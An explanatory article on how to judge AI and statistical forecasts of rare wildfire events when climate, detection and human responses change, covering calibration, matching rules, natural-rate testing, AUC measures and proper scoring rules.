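# Evaluating AI forecasts of rare high-stakes events when the world is changing

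## Why forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge

Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for comparing forecasts with what happened to learn how good the forecaster is. This is simple for daily temperature forecasts, because they can check a new thermometer reading every day. Disasters are harder because they happen so rarely. If an AI system gives a fire district a 2% chance of a major fire tomorrow and none occurs, we learn almost nothing about whether 2% was the right number.

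The case is close to real practice. The National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC), which coordinates wildfire response in the United States, publishes a seven-day outlook for each of its districts. NIFC's *Explanation of the 7-Day Significant Fire Potential Product* defines a large fire as one that matches the top 5% of the district's "daily largest fires" in a typical season. In northern California, the threshold ranges from 50 to 400 acres, depending on the district. On days marked as high risk, the chance of a large fire averages about 20% or better, and at 20%, four in five warnings are not followed by one.

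One day without a fire is weak evidence about whether a 2% forecast was right. Such a day had a probability of 99.8% if the true chance of fire was 0.2%, 98% if it was 2%, and 90% if it was 10%. Someone who thought 2% and 10% equally likely should therefore lean towards 2% by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. A fire would be stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely if the true chance is 10% as it is if the true chance is 2%. But it would not refute the forecast, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

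A thousand forecasts of a 2% chance of fire are easier to judge than one. If 2% is right, about 20 fires should follow. If the true probability is 0.2%, there should be about 2, and if it is 10%, about 100. This is why JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by an international working group of meteorologists, advises checking a set of probability forecasts rather than a single one.

### Calibration and discrimination

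A probability forecast is a stated chance, between 0 and 1, that a defined event will happen in a defined place and period. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens, and for disasters it can be tiny. *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity* (Di Giuseppe, McNorton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a square of land 9 km across that burns once a year. Its average chance of fire on any day is 1 in 365, or about 0.3%. A forecast of 0.3% may be exactly right for most days in that square, even though it looks uninformative.

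Good probability forecasts have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 2% of the cases given a 2% probability turn into events. They discriminate when the cases that turn into events get higher probabilities than the cases that do not. A forecaster can have either quality without the other, as the example of an imaginary district with two fires in ten days will show.

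| Day | Major fire? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | no | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 6 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 7 | no | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 8 | yes | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 30% | 0% |

Forecaster A gave all ten days a 20% chance of fire, and two of them had fires, so A is calibrated but cannot tell a fire day from a quiet one. Forecaster B gave 60% to the two days that had fires and 30% to the eight that didn't, which separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Forecaster C gave each day either 50% or 0%. Fires came on half of the 50% days and none of the 0% days, so C is calibrated and partly separates fire days from quiet ones.

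*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the same point with rain that falls every other day, and draws a lesson about expertise from it. B separates the rainy days from the dry ones but gives them the wrong probabilities. In hindsight, anyone could make B's forecasts perfect by replacing 60% with 100% and 30% with 0%. Relabelling can't help A, who hasn't separated the days at all. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without any knowledge of weather, whatever the weather does. A calibration test is therefore best treated as a minimal "sanity check", which is how *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes the weakest version of the test, a comparison of the average forecast with the overall share of events. Failing the test discredits a forecaster, but passing it is only weak evidence of skill. Proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster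 for reporting its true belief, account for both calibration and how well the forecasts separate events from non-events.

Both qualities can be detected even at very low probabilities, but only in a large collection of forecasts. The US Geological Survey (USGS) maps the chance that a new fire will grow beyond 500 acres, for each square kilometre and each day. The overall rate is about one in a million. USGS's *WFPI-based Large Fire Probability (WLFP)* compares predicted with observed rates for 2001–2017, testing each year with a model fitted to the other years. Where the predicted rate was 1 to 2 per million, the observed rate was 1.38 per million. Where the prediction was above 7 per million, the observed rate was 9.78, about seven times as high.

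### Three ways the world can change

These comparisons assume that future cases will resemble past ones. That assumption fails under nonstationarity, when the process that produces the events changes over time and past frequencies no longer describe the present. The State of Wildfires report for 2024–25, co-led by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), names climate change as a cause of more frequent and more severe extreme wildfires. Fires can become more frequent in several ways, which affect forecasters differently.

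In a hypothetical district, the chance of a major fire is 0.5% on an ordinary day and 5% on a severe day (hot, dry and windy). One day in ten is severe. A forecaster has learned these two probabilities from past records and keeps using them. The table lists three changes, each of which roughly doubles the number of fires.

| | Share of days that are severe | Chance on an ordinary day | Chance on a severe day | Base rate | Share of fires on severe days |
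|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.95% | 53% |
| Inputs change | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.85% | 81% |
| Base rate shifts | 10% | 1% | 9.5% | 1.85% | 51% |
| Relation changes | 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.85% | 27% |

When the inputs change, the district has more hot, dry days. The distribution of observed conditions, P(x), changes, but the probability of fire given those conditions, P(y|x), does not. The forecaster's two numbers are still right, so it stays calibrated, but anyone who relied on the old base rate is now wrong by half. Forecasts are harder to trust when the new conditions lie outside anything in the record. Canada's 2023 fire season began early, after a dry spring and a warm winter in which old fires kept smouldering, and it was far more widespread than any season in the data on which Di Giuseppe and colleagues had trained their model. Their forecasts still gave useful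 information up to ten days ahead, which is encouraging, although it is evidence from only one season.

A base-rate shift changes how often fires occur, P(y), but not the warning signs that accompany them, P(x|y). NIFC notes that sending crews to other regions slows a district's response to new ignitions, which raises the odds of a large fire. If this became permanent and raised the odds by the same factor on all kinds of days, every forecast would be too low, here by about half, but the forecasts would still rank days as well as before. Multiplying the forecast odds by that factor would correct them.

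A changed relation is the worst of the three. The probability of fire under the same observed conditions has changed, and by more for some conditions than for others. New housing at the forest's edge might bring sparks on mild days that used to be safe. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the forecaster is right on severe days but gives a third of the true probability on ordinary ones. A new power line might instead add fires mostly on windy days. Such changes worsen discrimination as well as calibration, and multiplying every forecast by the same factor can't correct the forecasts.

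Whether a change counts as one in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome depends on what the forecaster measures. Before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, two very wet springs produced an unusual amount of vegetation, which then dried out. For a model that uses only weather data, this was a change in the relation, because the same wind and dry air had become more dangerous. Di Giuseppe and colleagues include estimates of fuel in their model, so for them the build-up was an unusual input, and their forecast located the danger better than the standard fire weather index, which flagged a wide area. However, none of their model's nineteen inputs covers power lines, and its figures for population, urban land and roads are fixed, so new suburbs would change the relation between inputs and fire without changing the inputs.

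### Three kinds of AI forecaster

AI weather models learn from decades of atmospheric data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they predict conditions such as temperature, wind and rain. To get a probability, forecasters run a model many times with slight variations. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) describes the usual estimate as the share of runs in which the event occurs, and warns that users should always check these shares against observed frequencies over large samples. The method also gives only coarse estimates of low probabilities. Google's WeatherNext 2 produces 64 runs, so a raw count can give 1.6% or 3.1% but nothing in between. Its successor, described in Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), also learns directly from satellite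 and weather-station observations, starts a new forecast every hour and maps the probability of rain. The forecasts reach up to 15 days ahead, so observers can check them after anywhere from a few hours to about two weeks. These checks cover only the weather, and estimating the chance of fire from a forecast of hot wind takes a separate step.

Wildfire models take that step by learning from fire records. The model of Di Giuseppe and colleagues, which ECMWF has run since 2023, combines many simple decision trees and gives each 9 km square a daily probability that satellites will detect an active fire there. ECMWF now trains it on detections from several satellite systems and issues ten-day forecasts at 1 km resolution as well (ECMWF, 2026). Other designs don't use a grid. The system in *Set Prediction for Next-Day Active Fire Forecasting* (2026), for example, outputs a fixed number of candidate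 fires, each with a location and a score. Forecasters can start checking predictions a day later, although cloud and smoke hide some fires from the satellites. Forecasts of large fires take longer to check, because a fire that starts tomorrow may take days to grow past 500 acres.

Language-model forecasters use large language models to answer written questions about the world with probabilities. ForecastBench, an ongoing competition, tests them on economic series, stock prices, armed conflict and questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in results from mid-2026, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024, and it averages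 over many kinds of questions, so it does not isolate skill at forecasting rare disasters. The first scores arrive after about ten days and the main ranking after fifty, but a question's wording determines when it can be resolved, so one about a catastrophe before 2040 may stay open until 2040.

*AI4Fire* (2026) gave language models weather and land data for 1 km squares from 2021 and 2022 and asked whether a fire of at least 30 hectares would follow the next day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second at ranking the squares by risk, but it predicted fire in only 6.5% of cases, while fires followed in 33.9%. *AI4Fire* selected cases so that fires were far more common than in nature, which may explain part of the gap. Still, like Forecaster B, the model ranked the risks well but got their overall level wrong.

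### Rarity against change

Judging forecasts of rare events requires a long record. In a district where a major fire has a 2% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in twenty years is about two in three. Satellite records are roughly that long, and Di Giuseppe and colleagues point out that their two decades of global detections are short compared with the time between fires in many ecosystems, which ranges from decades to centuries. A 200-year record for this district would contain about four major fires, but much of it would describe forests, towns and a climate that no longer exist.

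Even within a decade, changes in risk can hide a forecaster's errors. Suppose the daily chance of fire is 1% for five years and 2% for the next five. A forecaster that gave 1.5% every day would look calibrated over the whole period, even though it was wrong every day. Using only the last five years would expose the error, but it would leave fewer days and fires to judge by, and a reliable judgment requires a minimum number of events.

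Evaluators can instead gather cases from a wider area, as USGS does when it counts fires over the whole contiguous United States. This supplies events without reaching far into the past, but JWGFVR warn that pooling unlike cases can hide variations in performance and make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Di Giuseppe and colleagues explain that when fire forecasts are too high in one region and too low in another, the errors cancel and the total looks reliable.

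An AI forecaster has the same problem as whoever evaluates it, because both rely on data from the past. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) reports that AI weather models do well on the short-range forecasts they were built for, but respond in "very diverse and mostly unreliable" ways when experimenters raise ocean temperatures everywhere. According to Gavin, the models depend on the correlations they have learned continuing to hold.

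An average over many ordinary days can hide poor forecasts of rare extremes. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared AI models trained on 1979–2017 with ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all of 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately than the physics-based model, and all of them forecast wind more accurately. But in the cases that broke records from the training period, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every forecast range. This result may not apply to WeatherNext 3, which is newer than the models tested. Still, an evaluator who had only the full-year averages would have rated most of those AI models above the physics-based one, with no evidence of how they would perform in record heat.

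## Fixing the event, the test cases and the record before scoring

A forecaster's score depends on what the evaluator counts as the event. For fire, the evaluator has to choose a size threshold, an area, a time window, how far off a forecast can be and still count as a hit, and which record to use to determine whether a fire happened. The evaluator should make these choices before scoring, because otherwise they could try several options and keep the one that makes a favoured model look best.

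Widening the area and time window can turn a rare event into a common one. Suppose a cell 10 km across has a 0.1% chance of fire each day. If cells and days are independent, the chance that at least one cell burns in a district of 100 such cells is about 10% on any day and 50% over a week. Real fires cluster, so the true figures would be lower.

Processing the data can change the event too. *PyroAdapt* (2026) tests fire models on 666 grid cells in California over one year, and labels a cell as burning if vegetation burned in it or in any cell within 0.4 degrees (roughly 40 km). By this rule, 6.1% of the 243,090 cell-days count as fires, and only 14 days of the year have none. Counting only the cells that burned would give a lower base rate for the same fires.

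*Predicting next-week VIIRS fire detections in Bolivia* (2026) shows how to fix such details. VIIRS is a satellite instrument that detects the heat of fires. The benchmark uses the VIIRS on one satellite, keeps only nominal- and high-confidence detections of presumed vegetation fires, and removes duplicates by a fixed rule. A second run adds low-confidence detections to the outcomes without changing the model's record of past fires, which isolates the effect of counting those detections as outcomes.

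### Fixed and percentile thresholds

USGS uses a fixed threshold of 500 acres, while NIFC uses a percentile that differs by district. Both kinds of threshold keep their meaning from year to year in a stable climate, but when the climate is warming, it matters whether the evaluator updates the percentile.

Suppose summer afternoon temperatures in a town are normally distributed with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The hottest 5% of days exceed 36.6°C. If warming raises the mean by 2°C without changing the spread, about 12.6% of days will exceed 36.6°C. But an evaluator who recalculates the top 5% from recent summers will move the threshold to 38.6°C, and the base rate will stay at 5%.

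A fixed threshold tests whether the forecaster has kept up with the rise in dangerous heat. It suits harms that begin at a physical level, such as the temperature at which equipment fails. An updated percentile tests whether the forecaster can identify days that are unusually hot for their period, which is useful for deciding where to send scarce crews. But it hides the trend, because a forecaster that said 5% every day would stay calibrated even though days above 36.6°C had become two and a half times as common.

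A percentile taken from a fixed reference period, such as 1991–2020, doesn't have this problem, because it gives each place its own fixed threshold. Evaluators should therefore state the reference period and, where both questions matter, score both kinds of event.

### How near a miss counts as a hit

If a model predicts fire in one cell and the cell next to it burns, strict scoring counts two errors, a false alarm and a miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Lledó's *Scale-dependent verification* gives an example in which a forecast that puts a real feature in slightly the wrong place gets a larger average error than a forecast with no feature at all. Evaluators can avoid the double penalty by accepting near misses, but the scores then depend heavily on how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

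Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, measured this dependence. They built WILDFIRE-FM, a model trained on Californian weather, fire detections, vegetation and terrain, and compared it with ten general models of the weather or the Earth's surface. They attached a small trainable network, or "head", to each general model to turn its internal features into fire predictions. Before comparing the models, they fixed an "evaluation contract" that specifies the task, metric, matching rule, scope (which cells count) and permitted heads. They treat two scores as comparable only if all five are the same.

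Their main metric is F1, which requires yes-or-no predictions, so they chose a cut-off above which a model's output counts as predicting fire. If TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one with no hits. It leaves out correct predictions of no fire, so the large number of cells without fires can't inflate it.

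Xu and colleagues then scored the same predictions under three matching rules. Exact matching requires a fire in the same 5 km cell at the same time and gives WILDFIRE-FM an F1 of about 0.5%. Tolerated matching accepts a fire up to eight cells (40 km) away in each direction and gives 30%. Union matching also accepts a fire up to three time steps earlier or later and gives 59%.

These tolerances are generous. Each prediction covers a square 85 km wide. Since the maps are six hours apart, union matching accepts a fire up to 18 hours before the predicted time. The model forecasts only 12 hours ahead, so some of its hits may be fires that satellites had already detected when it made the forecast.

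The matching rule also changes which model looks best. The table gives ranks among all eleven models in brackets.

| Model | Share of cells marked as fire | Exact F1 | Tolerated F1 | Union F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 0.07% | 2.1% (1) | 29.4% (3) | 37.4% (4) |
| WILDFIRE-FM | 1.7% | 0.5% (2) | 29.7% (2) | 59.1% (2) |
| FuXi | 0.5% | 0.4% (3) | 21.0% (4) | 37.3% (5) |
| ClimaX | 5.7% | 0.3% (4) | 29.8% (1) | 60.2% (1) |
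| Prithvi-WxC | 62% | 0.1% (11) | 7.2% (11) | 20.2% (11) |

AlphaEarth, which learned from satellite imagery, falls from first to fourth, and ClimaX, a weather and climate model, rises from fourth to first. The gap between ClimaX and WILDFIRE-FM is too small to mean much, given how results varied between training runs, but ClimaX's 23-point lead over AlphaEarth is large enough to be meaningful. A likely reason is that AlphaEarth marks very few cells, and models that mark more cells tend to score higher under a generous rule. Prithvi-WxC marked 62% of all cells on average and still scored 20% under union matching, so a 20% score under that rule is not evidence of skill.

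The choice of which cells to score can also change how models rank. When Xu and colleagues counted only the 5% of cells with the most past fires, WILDFIRE-FM's union score rose to 73% and it overtook ClimaX, which scored 69%.

The right tolerance depends on the decision the forecast informs. A forecast that is 40 km off may still help officials send crews to the right part of the state, but it could lead them to evacuate the wrong town. It seems best to publish the exact score next to the tolerant one.

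Some scores compare neighbourhoods instead of requiring an exact match. For each point, the Fractions Skill Score compares the share of surrounding cells where the event was forecast with the share where it was observed. A perfect score is 1. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, found that forecasting the event too frequently often raises the score. Suppose the observed shares have a standard deviation twice their mean and a correlation of 0.3 with the forecast shares. By Antonio's formula, a forecast with the right frequency and spread scores 0.44, and doubling its frequency without changing its spread raises the score to 0.49. Antonio therefore advises setting thresholds by percentile, so that the forecast and observations have equally many events. Overforecasting then no longer affects the score, so the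 evaluator has to check the frequency separately.

The WILDFIRE-FM study is also limited to a single fire season, with June to August 2024 used for training, September for choosing cut-offs and October for testing. It is good evidence that matching rules can reverse a ranking, but it can't show how well any of these models performs when conditions change from one year to the next.

### Testing at the natural rate

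Because fires are rare, developers often train models on a balanced sample, with as many fires as non-fires. This is reasonable for training but bad for testing. Phelps and Woolford (2021) showed this in *Guidelines for effective evaluation and comparison of wildland fire occurrence prediction models*, using human-caused fires around Lac La Biche in Alberta, Canada. They divided the region into cells of 10 km by 10 km by one day. The years 1996–2011 gave over 900,000 cells, of which only 550 had a fire. They trained four models on those 550 cells and 550 cells without fire: a logistic regression, a neural network, and two models that combine many decision trees (bagged trees and a random forest).

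The test set covered 2012–2016 and had 193 fires in 291,312 cells, or about one in 1,500. The four models appeared to identify fires very well on a balanced sample from those years, but all four grossly overpredicted fires on the full set.

The models were trained on data in which half of all cells burn. A 50% forecast from such a model therefore means that the cell looks about as dangerous as average, so its real chance of burning is the base rate, about 0.06%. A 90% forecast means the odds are nine times higher, but the real chance is still about 0.5%. These errors add up across the roughly 240 cells in the region. A model that gave each cell a 10% chance would predict 24 fires a day, while the region had about one every six days.

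A balanced test understates the share of alarms that would be false when fires are rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of the cells with fires and 10% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of each, 89% of its alarms would be correct. On the full Lac La Biche test set, it would raise about 154 correct alarms and 29,000 false ones, so only 0.5% would be correct.

The balanced test also reversed the ranking of the bagged trees and the random forest on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The bagged trees scored better in the balanced test but worse on the full set. Fires get half the weight in the balanced average, although they make up less than 0.1% of real cases. Anyone choosing by the balanced score would have picked the worse model based on a difference that could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.51). The random forest's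 lead on the full set was very unlikely to be chance (p far below 0.001).

Evaluators should therefore test on every cell. If that is impractical, they can sample the quiet cells and weight each sampled cell by the number of cells it represents. Developers can also correct a model for its balanced training. Phelps and Woolford's follow-up, *Comparing calibrated statistical and machine learning methods for wildland fire occurrence prediction* (2021), calibrated several kinds of model for the same region and found that a simpler statistical method could perform about as well as machine learning. But such a correction uses the base rate of past years, so the forecasts will be miscalibrated if the base rate shifts.

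### AUC-ROC and AUC-PR

Two common measures, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR, test only how well a model ranks cases, and neither needs a cut-off. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen cell with a fire has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen cell without one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It equals the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots the share of fires caught against the share of cells without fires that are flagged, as the cut-off falls. AUC-PR is the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of fires caught). Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, which is about 0.0007 at Lac La Biche.

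When events are rare, AUC-ROC can hide large practical differences. Suppose two models catch all 193 fires in the Lac La Biche test set, but one must flag 1% of the cells without fires to do so and the other only 0.1%. The first raises about 2,900 false alarms and has a precision of 6%. The second raises about 290 and has a precision of 40%, yet their AUC-ROC values differ by less than 0.01.

The real models showed the same pattern. Phelps and Woolford found a difference of 24% in AUC-ROC and 795% in AUC-PR from the worst model to the best. The differences between the random forest and the neural network were 1.5% and 69%, respectively.

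They recommend AUC-PR for this reason, but it has weaknesses. With so few fires, swapping the two highest-ranked cells can change it by 0.0039, nearly six times the value for guessing. It also rises when fires become more common, even if the model is no better at separating cells with fires from those without. AUC-ROC doesn't rise in that case, so it makes sense to report both when the base rate is changing. Neither measure reflects the overprediction at Lac La Biche, because both depend only on how the cells are ranked, and dividing every forecast by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged.

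A good ranking doesn't guarantee good yes-or-no warnings. When Xu and colleagues chose each model's head by AUC-PR instead of F1, union F1 fell by 17 points for AlphaEarth and 9 for WILDFIRE-FM, although seven of the eleven models lost nothing.

### Whole and recent test years

Many developers shuffle all their data and test on a random part of it. A fire model is then trained on other map cells from the same fire seasons it is tested on, so the test is closer to filling gaps in a map than to forecasting. *Where there's Smoke, there's Fire* (Gholami, Kodandapani and colleagues, 2021) compared random splits with splits by year in three forest landscapes in India. In one of them, Nilgiris, a random forest model had an AUC-ROC of 0.95 on a random quarter of the data. When trained only on earlier years, it scored 0.59 on all of 2016 and 0.27, worse than guessing, on all of 2015.

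The test set should cover whole years because fire risk changes with the season, and a good result for October is little evidence of how well a model will forecast in July. The years should also be recent, because their conditions are the closest available to those in which people will use the forecasts. *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (2026) trains on 2000–2020, validates on 2021–2022 and tests on 2023–2024. The base rate differs between these periods, which the study treats as realistic.

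*DailyWildfireCAN* (2026), a benchmark for the spread of fires in Canada, tests models on a later year, on new regions, and on both together. The first test uses 2024 fires in regions included in the training data, the second uses 2017–2023 fires in held-out regions, and the third and hardest uses 2024 fires in the held-out regions. The benchmark also removes training fires within 50 km of the held-out regions, so that a model can't benefit from fires just across the boundary.

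A single test year can still mislead. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (Guillen, Zanca and Barriere, 2026) tested one design of fire-spread model on four years. Its average precision, a measure much like AUC-PR, ranged from 0.36 in 2019 to 0.58 in 2021. A simple forecast that tomorrow's fire will cover the same area as today's also did worst in 2019 and best in 2021, which suggests that some years are easier to predict. In eight of the paper's twelve runs, the training data included years after the test year, data no real forecaster could have. A stricter evaluation would train only on years before the test year, repeat this for several test years and compare models only on the same test years.

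### When detection changes

Even a well-chosen test is unreliable if the record includes a larger share of events in some years than in others. Suppose the true chance of a fire is 5% and satellites detect 60% of fires, so the recorded rate is 3%. If a new satellite raises detection to 80%, the recorded rate will rise to 4%. Recorded fires will have increased by a third although real fires haven't, and a forecaster calibrated to the old record will seem to forecast too low.

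Several such changes are under way. NASA's *NOAA 21 VIIRS Active Fire Detection Data Now Available* (2024) announced a third VIIRS satellite for the service that supplied WILDFIRE-FM's fire labels, and gave late 2026 as the expected end of life for the oldest of the three, Suomi NPP. The older MODIS instruments fly on two satellites that NASA (2025) planned to begin shutting down in late 2026 or early 2027. Both satellites have drifted out of their designed orbits and now pass over at different times of day than they used to, and fires burn more strongly at some hours than others. NASA is still investigating how the drift affects the fire data.

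Human reporting also changes. *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* uses records of more than 57,000 US wildfires from 1878 to 2015, and says that most are recent partly because reporting increased. Missing reports can also make a year look quiet. *Decreasing Fires in Mediterranean Europe* found at least five years with no recorded burning in 35 of 251 districts, and excluded those years as suspected missing data. This is sensible, but it may also remove years that really were quiet and so make fires look more common than they are. *Regional variation in fire weather controls the reported occurrence of Scottish wildfires* warns that Scottish records probably over-represent fires in accessible and urban areas. A model could do well on such data partly by learning where people report fires.

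Records of the same event can also differ. *A global wildfire dataset for the analysis of fire regimes* contains all the largest fires that California's fire agency listed for 2001–2017, but gives considerably different burned areas. With a 500-acre threshold, a fire could therefore count as an event in one record and not in the other. Satellites also detect heat from volcanoes, gas flares and steel plants, and NASA provides a map layer for identifying these sources. Satellites detect deliberate burns too, but the main US database of fire reports leaves them out, according to *A monthly gridded burned area database of national wildland fire data*.

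The simplest remedy is to use one instrument throughout, as the Bolivian benchmark does for 2012 to January 2026. This gives up the better detection of newer satellites, and it works only as long as the instrument lasts. Where the records of two instruments overlap, evaluators can score the forecasts against both and estimate a conversion between them, though the right conversion may differ between grassland and forest or between small and large fires. They can also raise the size threshold, since large fires are rarely missed, but this leaves fewer events to score. If a forecaster's ranking or calibration depends on which reasonable record is used, evaluators should report that uncertainty instead of choosing one record.

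### When a warning prevents the fire

People act on forecasts and so change what happens, which is a harder problem that would remain even with a perfect record of fires. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance of a large fire on each of 100 days if nobody acts. Each day the fire agency moves in extra crews and the power company switches off exposed lines, which cuts the chance to 5%. About five large fires follow instead of about 20. The forecasts then look four times too high, and many good warnings look like false alarms.

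Retraining on these outcomes could be dangerous. The model would learn to forecast fairly low risk on hot, windy days, which are safe only because people responded. If it then stopped issuing warnings, the crews would stay away and the fires would return. The opposite error can occur in the districts that lent the crews, where lending them raises the risk and may make a low forecast look worse than it was.

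One remedy is to score forecasts of something the response can't change. Cutting power doesn't affect the wind or the dryness of the vegetation, and extra crews affect how far fires spread much more than how many start. But a forecaster could predict the wind perfectly and still be wrong about the chance of fire. Another remedy is to test forecasts on years before anyone used them, or to run a new system in secret alongside the old one. But old years may no longer resemble the present, and it is hard to justify keeping a good warning secret. The agency will also still respond to the old system's warnings, which can change the outcomes used to score the new one.

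Agencies can also log what they did each day, so that evaluators can separate days with a response from days without one. A plain comparison is misleading because agencies respond on the most dangerous days. A fairer one uses days just above and just below the level that triggers a response. If power companies cut power when the forecast chance of fire reaches 10%, days at 9.9% and 10.1% should be nearly alike except for the power cut. But an evaluator needs about 430 days on each side to tell a 10% chance of fire from a 5% one with the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). The result also applies only near the trigger, so it gives little information about the extreme days that matter most.

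A forecaster could instead state two probabilities of fire, one with the planned response and one without it. The evaluator then knows which forecast to compare with the record. But only one of the two situations happens, so testing the other forecast still requires an assumption about the response's effect.

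## Scoring the probability of a rare event

Once the event, the test cases and the record are settled, the evaluator needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The choice matters a great deal when events are rare. Some natural formulas give the best score to a forecaster who says disasters never happen, and even two sound formulas can rank the same two forecasters differently.

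### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a major problem with scoring weather forecasts. Forecasters could often improve their scores by "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. Brier proposed a score for probabilities that would remove this incentive. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average of (f − y)², where f is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's own version also counted the squared error on "no event", so it ran from 0 to 2, and older scores may need halving before they are compared with newer ones.

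The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, averaged over cases. If f is the forecast probability of the event, each case scores −log f if the event happens and −log(1 − f) if it doesn't. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and a forecast of 50% scores one bit whatever happens.

Both scores are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The score is strictly proper if reporting any other probability makes their expected score worse.

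The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a fire is q and states f. The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (f − q)² is smallest when f = q. For the log score, the expected loss is

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f).

With natural logarithms, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to f is (f − q) / (f(1 − f)). This is negative when f is below q and positive when f is above q, so the expected loss is lowest at f = q.

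The same algebra holds if q is the true probability rather than a belief. It then gives the excess score, which is the expected loss of a forecast beyond that of the true probability. The excess Brier score is (f − q)², and the excess log score is

q log(q/f) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

A forecaster who states the true probabilities still doesn't get a Brier score of zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) simulated sets of 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such a forecaster's median score was 0.166, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.154 and 0.179. A Brier score therefore means little without knowing what score was achievable on the same cases.

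### A thousand cells and one fire

Phelps and Woolford show what can go wrong with an improper score. In their example, each of 1,000 map cells has a 0.1% chance of burning, and exactly one burns. One model correctly gives every cell 0.1%, and another gives every cell zero. The table compares the two models on mean absolute error (the average gap between forecast and outcome), the Brier score and the log score.

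| Score (lower is better) | Correct model (0.1%) | No-fire model (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.001998 | 0.001000 |
| Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.001000 |
| Log score, in bits | 0.0114 | infinite |

The useless model scores twice as well as the correct one on mean absolute error. The expected error is q + f(1 − 2q), which falls as the forecast f falls whenever the event's probability q is below one half. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected error by stating zero for every event that is less likely than not. In this example, the no-fire model has the lower error unless at least 500 of the 1,000 cells burn.

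The correct model's Brier score is better by only 0.1%. Phelps and Woolford take this as a reason to prefer the log score, and cite a 2010 paper by Benedetti that reached the same conclusion. The percentage makes the Brier score look slightly worse than it is, because nearly all of the 0.000999 is the unavoidable q(1 − q). But anyone who rounds to three decimal places will see a tie between the correct model and one that never predicts a fire.

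The log score has an advantage here even without the infinite penalty. A third model that gives every cell 0.01%, a tenth of the true probability, has a log score 18% worse than the correct model's and a Brier score only 0.08% worse.

Any score can be misleading by chance in a sample this small. In about 37% of such sets of 1,000 cells, no cell burns, and the no-fire model then has the best result on all three scores.

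### What each score treats as a serious error

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. One forecaster says 0.1%, perhaps because they haven't noticed that the risk has risen tenfold. Another says 5%. The table gives the excess scores for these and three other forecasts.

| Forecast when the truth is 1% | Excess Brier score | Excess log score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000100 | infinite |
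| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.020 |
| 2.5% | 0.000225 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.2401 | 0.919 |

If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 5% is about 20 times as bad as a forecast of 0.1% on the Brier score, but less than twice as bad on the log score. The expected Brier penalty for a wrong forecast depends only on its distance from the true probability, and 0.1% is 0.9 percentage points away. On this score, 5% is 16 times as bad as even a forecast of zero. The log score depends much more on ratios, so a forecast that is too low by a factor of ten is a large error even though the distance is small.

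The scores also rank some forecasters in opposite orders. A forecast of 0.1% beats one of 2.5% on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score. As *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out, strictly proper scores have to agree only that a perfect forecaster is best, so they can rank real, imperfect forecasters differently.

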